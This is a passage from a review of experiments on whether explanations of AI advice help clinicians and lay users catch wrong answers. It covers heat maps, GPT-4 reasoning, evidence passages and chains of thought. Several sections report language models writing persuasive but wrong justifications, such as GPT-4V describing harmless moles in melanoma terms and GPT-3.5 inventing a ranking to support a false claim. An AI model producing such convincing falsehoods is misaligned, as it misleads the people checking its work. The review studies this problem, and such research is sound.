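| **Right advice** | Confusing: the clinician may reject a right answer | Convincing: the clinician has good reason to accept |
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the clinician may notice the mistake | Misleading: the clinician may accept a wrong answer |

A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice when the heat map highlights a relevant area. For example, an AI might label an X-ray as pneumonia when the hazy area at the base of one lung is caused by partly collapsed tissue. A heat map that highlighted the shoulder would make the doctor suspicious, but one that highlighted the hazy area would probably be reassuring, because the doctor would see the haziness there. Haziness fits both diagnoses, however, so confirming that it is present doesn't show whether pneumonia is more likely than collapsed tissue.

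Text had its largest effect when wrong advice came with one of the better explanations. In those cases, participants who saw text agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than participants who saw no explanation. Text also made participants more likely to accept correct advice that came with a poor explanation, which improved their accuracy by 6.6 points compared with heat maps. Participants seem to have been less sensitive to the quality of text explanations than to that of heat maps.

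When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, accuracy was highest with text and a heat map together. It was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. The benefit of the combination remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people used both sources to judge whether the AI was right. For example, a doctor might notice that the text described the left lung while the heat map highlighted the right lung.

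A hospital could not count on that gain, because it applies only to the convincing and revealing cases. A doctor who could tell those from the misleading ones would already know whether the advice was right. Over all cases, the combination was not significantly better than advice alone.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

As in the prediction tests, measuring what an explanation adds means comparing it with the same advice alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction significantly improved their accuracy, but adding the heat map brought no further significant gain. Because everyone completed the conditions in the same order, practice may explain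 part of either increase.

In an experiment published in 2023, Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and others also tested how a systematically biased model affects clinicians' diagnoses. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

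| Clinicians and model | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Replacing the ordinary model with the biased one lowered the hospital clinicians' accuracy by about 14 points, while adding heat maps changed it by about two. The small improvement from heat maps with the biased model could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, so heat maps were not an adequate safeguard against this kind of error.

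Some trials can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it accompanies. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. No group saw the predictions without SHAP, and the physicians were considering each patient for a second time, so the gain could have come from the predictions, the explanations or the second look.

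### Marked regions and comparison images

An explanation may be more useful to someone who would otherwise overlook a sign of disease. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested this with 222 physicians, some of them radiologists and the others working in internal or emergency medicine. All received correct written advice about each chest X-ray, with or without a mark on the image showing where the condition was visible.

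The marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points. The radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that specialists benefit less, because the two gains are close and the analysis did not test the difference between them. The mark also seemed to help the radiologists considerably on the most difficult X-ray, so the difficulty of the case may matter as much as the physician's specialty.

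All the advice was right, so a physician who agreed with it without looking at the image would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore could not show whether the marks helped people see the disease or made them more willing to agree. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes another experiment with only correct advice and recommends that future work include different types of AI error.

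In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each saw eight chest X-rays with AI advice, two of which came with wrong advice. One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

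| Advice | Box around a region | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was right. Their small disadvantage when it was wrong was not significant, but two wrong suggestions per physician may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. Physicians also decided faster with boxes and tended to follow the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate boxes as significantly more useful or feel more confident with them, so they may not have noticed this influence.

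When the advice was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and the radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The boxes were also more precise when the reported confidence was high, so the result might reflect the reported confidence, the precision of the boxes or both.

Three radiologists made the boxes and comparison images by hand to imitate an accurate AI system. The experiment therefore shows how physicians respond to clear, expertly drawn explanations. A Grad-CAM heat map is coarser and often highlights the wrong area, so it might not help as much.

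### Explanations written by language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

The short output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief justification of each. The step-by-step output gave one diagnosis with detailed reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues call this a chain of thought, although their published example gives the diagnosis before the reasons, as an ordinary justification would.

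| Output | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | +5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| List | 65% | +2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists with the step-by-step output were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short output and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list. Spitzer and colleagues think detailed reasoning helped the radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. The comparison with the list fits this explanation, but radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the step-by-step output as with the short one. These rates are also based on only four to seven wrong answers for each type of output, and the wrong answers were not all for the same patients.

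The larger problem is that changing the form of the output also changed GPT-4's answers. The step-by-step advantage persisted after adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect. They object that this removes the patients for whom the choice of output mattered most, but it mattered for those patients at least partly because GPT-4 had given some radiologists better advice than others. The experiment supports asking GPT-4 for step-by-step answers, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning improved the radiologists' judgement. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists.

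In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and predictions from an image classifier. The physicians saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a heat map, similar images or text. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, wrote the text to support the classifier's prediction. The text therefore gave reasons for the diagnosis but did not explain how the classifier had reached it.

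Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 when it came with a text explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. That matches the averages in the 2025 version of the study, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of adding text runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

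### Expertise and resistance to wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Text had the largest effect on them in both directions:

| Explanation | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
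| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The AI was right for ten of the twelve photographs each person saw, so text explanations produced the largest average gain, at 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the prediction alone would be better once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

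When the melanoma classifier was wrong, GPT-4V sometimes described a harmless but irregular mole in terms that fitted melanoma, such as having two halves that did not match. As in Kayser and colleagues' misleading combination, many of the visible details were real but did not justify the diagnosis.

Wrong advice hardly changed the primary care physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. That may be true, but the physicians had a much harder task than the public, and their accuracy was low even without the wrong advice. A physician who would have made the wrong diagnosis unaided can switch to the AI's different wrong diagnosis and get the same score.

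The same problem affects the study's measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three photographs with wrong advice. If they had ignored the AI and been right 11.5% of the time, about three-quarters of them would still have got all of those photographs wrong. Medical students counted as deferential more often than physicians, but less knowledgeable people would tend to do so even if they didn't follow the AI. A better test would record how often each person changed their diagnosis to match the AI's.

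The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, the proportion classed as deferential rose most with text explanations, by 19 points. Kayser and colleagues' participants also saw the advice together with the X-ray, which may partly explain why text misled them despite their medical training. This is a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

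### Why the results disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. These counts can't settle whether explanations work, because their effect depends on how often the AI's advice is wrong and how hard the task is. An explanation that mainly increases agreement with the AI will appear to improve performance in an experiment where all the advice is correct, and to worsen it in one where much of the advice is wrong.

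In that review, explanations also had mixed effects on trust and related attitudes, increasing them in four studies, decreasing them in three and having no effect in three. A decrease can be a good result, since some of the explanations that lowered trust accompanied wrong advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the system more and felt more confident when its advice came with text and marked regions than when it came alone. But the added trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the system too little before.

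Xu and colleagues used a more informative measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. For the primary care physicians, it was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text explanations. Those who saw text had a better sense of when they were right, even though text brought the smallest average gain in accuracy. This could help patients if unsure physicians asked a specialist, but the experiment did not give them that option.

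### From test cases to patient care

The experiments leave out much of what clinicians normally do. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment had a photograph but no medical history, and they could not examine the patient or order a test. Jabbour and colleagues provided symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results as well as X-rays, which is closer to hospital work, but their participants could not watch a patient respond to treatment and then revise the diagnosis.

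Researchers also controlled how often the AI was wrong. In Kayser and colleagues' study, the AI gave wrong advice in 30% of cases, and in Jabbour and colleagues' study, half of the AI-assisted cases used the biased model. Clinicians who see errors this often may become more cautious than they would be with a system that is rarely wrong. Some experiments only simulated the AI, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 healthcare papers from their review for this reason.

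Most participants used a system for a single session. Over several months, a clinician might learn which kinds of suggestion to distrust, or might stop reading the explanations. Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show such changes, and that higher pay for good performance doesn't recreate the conditions of clinical work.

More accurate diagnoses do not necessarily lead to better outcomes for patients. Accuracy scores usually count every mistake equally, but a mistaken suspicion of pneumonia may lead to a few days of unnecessary antibiotics, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Other staff may also catch an error before it affects treatment. To find out whether an explanation improves care, a hospital would have to give two groups of clinicians the same working AI model, show the explanation to only one group, and compare their patients' outcomes.

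## Experiments with people checking text and answers from language models

Unlike clinicians, people who ask a chatbot a question usually have to rely on what the text itself lets them check. Researchers have studied how people classify a text in front of them with a model's help and how they judge whether a system's answer to a question is correct.

### Classifying reviews and answering law-exam questions

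Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when a model explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people correctly classified 51% of reviews as genuine or deceptive when working alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model classified 87% correctly on its own.

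Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. Some participants read 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 practice questions for the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each group passed the screening.

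Most groups saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. One-sided explanations supported only the model's answer. They highlighted words that LIME had scored as influential or, for the law questions, gave a short written argument. Two-sided explanations also supported the second most likely answer in the same way. Adaptive explanations were two-sided only when the model's confidence was low.

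On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a one-sided explanation. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone did in any task. On beer reviews and law questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Text explanations later had the same effect on doctors.

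For book reviews, however, one-sided explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly on their own, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

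### What a perfect user could have gained

When an explanation does not help, people may have failed to use it, or it may have had nothing to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a calculation that separates these possibilities. It imagines a perfect user who knows how often each combination of clues goes with each correct answer and always makes the best choice. With information V, this user's expected score is

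$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where u(a,s) is the score for choosing a when the truth is s. If only accuracy matters, u is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the perfect user's score with no information about the case from their score after reading the text. This is the most that anyone could gain from the text.
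2. Take the decisions that people make without the explanation, and calculate how much better the perfect user would do with those decisions and the explanation than with the decisions alone.
3. Run an experiment to measure how much the explanation actually improves people's scores.

A program computes the explanation from the text and the model's prediction, so a perfect reader of the text would learn nothing new from it. The explanation can help only people who miss something in the text.

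Some invented numbers show how step 2 works. Suppose half of 100 reviews are positive, and people classify 85 correctly. A highlighted word points to the right label for 80. The person and the highlight disagree about 25 reviews, and the person is right about 15 of those. The perfect user should therefore always side with the person, and the highlight adds nothing. Now suppose people have to spot fake reviews and get only 55 right, while the highlight is right for 75. They disagree about 40, and the highlight is right about 30 of those, so the perfect user should follow the highlight. (Both examples assume that errors are equally common for the two labels.)

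| Information available to the perfect user | Positive or negative: number right | Genuine or fake: number right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Highlight | 80 | 75 |
| Person's decision | 85 | 55 |
| Person's decision and highlight | 85 | 75 |
| **Gain from adding the highlight to the decision** | **0** | **20** |

Guo and colleagues applied the calculation to Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews and to a 2019 experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. The explanations of beer and book reviews could add almost nothing to people's own decisions, except for the one-sided explanations of book reviews. The measured effects on accuracy were also small, between −2 and +1 percentage points. People were poor at spotting deceptive hotel reviews, so explanations could help more with that task. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with LIME heat maps and by 8 with similar examples.

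But heat maps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, perhaps closer reading.

Guo and colleagues say their calculation would have predicted the disappointing results for beer and book reviews, but they did the calculation after the results were known. They also had to group similar texts to estimate the frequencies, which could hide details that an explanation brings out. Still, they sensibly advise testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack.

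### Evidence that people read or hear

A system that answers questions from Wikipedia can show readers the passage it used. Unlike highlights in a review, which mark text the reader already has, the passage may be new to them. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such passages help people reject wrong answers.

Each of seven versions had 75 online workers. Each worker accepted or rejected the system's answers to 40 questions that people had typed into Google. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

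| What people received | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Answer, confidence and a summary written by a person | 71.3% | not tested |
| Answer, confidence and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and a whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The same passage worked significantly better in writing than in speech. Listeners did better with a single sentence than with a passage, but for readers the difference was not significant. A spoken passage lasted 30 to 40 seconds, and listeners can't skip ahead or look back as readers can. Listeners also did worse with the summary, which was as short as the single sentence but contained more information.

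An earlier version of the paper, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), reports that people accepted 40% of wrong answers with spoken confidence alone, 34% with a spoken sentence of evidence and 30% with a written passage of evidence. Evidence therefore reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

Between 60% and 65% of these mistakes occurred because the evidence was plausible and on the right subject but did not support the answer. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but its evidence described him only as a Portuguese priest and friar. In another 30–35%, matching words seem to have misled people. For example, the system answered that 30 baseball teams play in the National League, but its evidence gave 30 as the total for two leagues, with 15 in each.

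The researchers removed questions where the system was right but the evidence did not support its answer. This made the evidence a better guide than it would be in ordinary use. They also tested confidence without evidence only in speech, so the advantage of written evidence over confidence may come partly from reading instead of listening.

### An explanation or the original passages

A language model can save the reader time by reading the passages and explaining its conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify.

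People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and 74% with an explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read the same passages. They needed 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. Dividing the claims by whether the model's conclusion was right shows the cost of that speed:

| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
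|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

The model judged 78% of the claims correctly. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, the passages would be a better choice than the explanations if its accuracy were below about 70%. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, which favours explanations on average, but the remaining mistakes could be just as persuasive.

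Showing people arguments both for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on the model but made them less accurate when the model was right. GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. The supporting argument repeated this ranking, while the opposing one correctly put him fifth. Someone who saw only the two arguments could not tell which ranking was right.

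### Contradictions and sources

When people rejected one of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried as false, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Readers could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first asked people to think aloud while using a language model, then tested the features that seemed to affect how much they relied on it. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. Clickable sources were the most useful, because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

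Contradictions can help readers, but developers would not add them deliberately, and better models should produce fewer. Sources can remain useful as models improve, but readers must open them and find the relevant passage to check an answer. The mere presence of a link can also increase trust. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust more than any other feature tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

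*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Several participants made few edits to the answers in the time available, so the experiment may have missed an effect. The experiment also shows that people who trust a model less do not necessarily check its answers more.

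### Longer answers and expressions of doubt

Extra text can make readers more confident without giving them anything more to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from trivia quizzes and exams, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) answered 50–63% of them correctly.

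People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, so the standard explanations did not convey useful information that the models had.

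In a second experiment, the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates became more accurate. Readers can't verify an expression of doubt, so it helps them only if the developer has tied it to a probability that predicts mistakes.

### Showing the chain of thought

A chain of thought gives readers many more statements to check, whether or not it is faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a chain of thought helps people judge answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which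 were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but in their results the full chain increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against them. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

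Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of 56.5% of the chains. When they found a chain helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of thought to see which ones people notice. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

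| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers could check an invented detail against the picture and a contradiction against the rest of the text, but to notice a missing step they had to work out what should have been there. Some may have noticed the gap and considered the step too obvious to mention. Because the question prompted people to consider errors, they would probably notice fewer in everyday use. They also received credit if they suspected the wrong step. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which participants must select the step that contains the error.

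Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of reasoning chains with phrases such as "without doubt" and 50.4% of those with words such as "perhaps", though their trust in the model hardly differed. These averages appear to include chains without planted errors, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms.

Missing steps were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six vision-language models. When prompted specifically about missing steps, a model used as a checker found 90% of them, but it also reported errors in half of the reasoning chains that had none.

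## Surveys, interviews and legal rules: what different readers ask for and receive

Researchers decide which explanation each participant in an experiment sees, but outside experiments, developers pick their own charts, manufacturers decide what appears on a doctor's screen, and the law determines what a lender must tell someone it has refused. Surveys, interviews and legal texts can show what people need, what they use and what the law requires, but not whether a format works. For instance, a company's letter can comply with a rule even if the people who receive it don't understand it.

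### What developers do with explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. They wanted to know why a model failed on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether new data had drifted from the training data. Some also needed reasons to give customers who complained. In financial firms, models had to pass an internal audit, and explanations could help auditors check whether a small change in the input caused a suspiciously large change in the output.

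The other thirty or so described how organisations had used explanations. Feature attributions were by far the most common, usually in the form of Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples. Engineers were the readers in five, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the other three. None of the eight explanations went to the person whose loan, insurance or review was at stake. Only one system produced counterfactuals, for a model about access to Medicare (the American public health insurance programme), and these too went to engineers.

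The interviews suggest this is partly because explanations often conflicted with the judgement of domain experts, which organisations tended to treat as the right answer. These conflicts arose partly because models had learned accidental patterns in the data. An engineer can use such a conflict to find a fault, but a company is unlikely to want to show it to a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a user waited, and some risked revealing private training data. A counterfactual has to describe a change that could really happen, which excludes one that requires an applicant to be ten years younger.

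Most of the organisations in this second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they probably took explanations more seriously than average. The interviews also predate today's chatbots, which give explanations in words to anyone who asks. The interviews are better evidence of why companies kept explanations in-house than of how many still do.

### Data scientists reading charts

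Developers may be the main readers of explanations, but they do not always read them well. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model. The researchers had built common problems into the exercise and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing them.

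| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The training data dated from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some ages had been overwritten with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Education appeared twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours had arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer had three different names | 1 |

A data scientist could recognise the first problem without a chart. The charts were most useful for the last four problems, which few people noticed. For instance, overwriting the ages made the predicted income jump at 38. One participant saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

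Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features look most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they were not ignoring the charts, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the other participants did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of the ratings favoured deployment.

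Few participants could say what the charts measured. For the chart of a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and 54.6% got it wrong. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. A technical job therefore does not guarantee that someone can interpret a feature score. Members of the public made similar mistakes with the QCancer scores.

People who used the additive model answered more questions correctly than those who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. The two groups had different models as well as different charts, so the study compared whole tools rather than charts alone. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. This could be because of their experience, or because of whatever led them to stay in the field.

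### Experts who distrust SHAP and novices who lean on it

To look more closely at experience, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, who used SHAP to explore a model of who survived the Titanic. The researchers classed participants as expert or novice mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. All were between 21 and 30, so the experts were well trained but did not have decades of practice.

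The experts started with the purpose of the data, formed hypotheses and sometimes used SHAP to check them. Several ignored SHAP and wrote their own code because they could not tell how it calculated its values. Some blamed SHAP for odd results that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly separated these sources of error. The novices started with the charts and built stories around them. One inferred that first-class passengers survived more often because they were near more lifeboats, a cause that SHAP scores cannot show.

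In a ten-question quiz, the novices scored 80.9% on average and the experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to the novices' closer reading of the charts. That is plausible, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the two groups may have been equally good. Close reading did not prevent mistakes. One novice misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another correctly said that women were.

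The groups also wanted different charts. Novices liked bar charts and called the denser displays cluttered or confusing. Experts found the bar charts too simple and preferred tables of counterfactuals and plots of how the prediction changes with a feature, because these let them draw their own conclusions. These preferences can help in deciding which charts to offer, but the quiz provided no evidence that the experts' preferred charts helped them understand more.

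*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) studied ten novices and ten experts using a program that lets people train models and view charts without programming. Novices again tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts more often found them incomplete, although the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues also report that the explanations improved users' confidence and their sense that they could predict the system, but everyone saw explanations, so the study had no baseline for measuring improvement.

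### Numbers that nobody could use

Data scientists at least know roughly what a model is. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made exactly the same moves but explained them differently:

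- One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language.
- One stated its move in ordinary language without a reason.
- One displayed only numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how good each available action is. The robot takes the action with the highest value, so if the screen shows 4.1, 2.0, 1.2 and −3.5, it will take the action rated 4.1. But participants did not know what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to, so they could not even work out the robot's next move.

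Both groups nevertheless trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons, according to *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021). People with an AI background associated numbers with logical thinking. They rated this robot the hardest to understand but also more intelligent, and many thought they could use the numbers later, for instance to diagnose a fault. People without that background could not understand the numbers and took this as a sign of intelligence. The group with AI training was more inclined to over-trust the numbers.

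Unlabelled numbers are an extreme case, and a labelled bar chart might not have the same effect. Viewers could not use the numbers, even though they were faithful to the robot's calculation. The sentences were readable but did not report that calculation, because Ehsan and colleagues produced them with a method that writes what a person might have been thinking while making the same moves. The study recorded impressions such as intelligence, friendliness and confidence in the robot, so it does not show which explanation would have helped someone operate it.

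Ehsan and Riedl suggest, but did not test, asking users what-if questions to make them think before they accept an explanation. More generally, they argue that designers can mislead people without intending to, which is a good reason to watch how real readers respond to an explanation before releasing it.

### What clinicians say they need and what researchers give them

*What Clinicians Want* (2019) surveyed clinicians and turned their stated needs into classes of explanation that developers could build. Surveying users before building explanations is sensible because it can reveal a need that no existing method meets, but people who have not yet worked with a system can only guess what would help them.

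The 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed show which formats researchers have put in front of people, mostly clinicians and medical students:

| Format | Studies |
|---|---|
| Visual, not interactive | 43 |
| Visual, interactive | 15 |
| Text only | 10 |
| Text with a non-interactive visual | 12 |
| Text with an interactive visual | 2 |

The explanations in 58 studies included feature importance, and 36 of those studies used nothing else. Only ten studies used rules and eight used counterfactuals. Researchers chose these formats, often because their software produced them, so the counts don't measure what clinicians prefer. As a result of these choices, researchers know much less about text than about pictures.

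The review also lists studies by what they measured, with 29 under trust but only one under correctness, its term for faithfulness. Most of this research therefore could not have detected an explanation that was convincing but false.

### Three arguments about one patient

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in words with eight physicians from two German epilepsy centres. The task was to decide whether a patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) or a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. Doctors seldom see the event, and no single symptom is enough for a diagnosis, so they weigh signs that support one diagnosis against signs that exclude the others.

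The researchers trained a network of probabilities on patient records and used LIME and a counterfactual method to select features. They then put the features into templates, which in slightly simplified wording were:

| Type of argument | Template for diagnosis X |
|---|---|
| Supporting features | Because feature 1 is A and feature 2 is B, X is most likely. |
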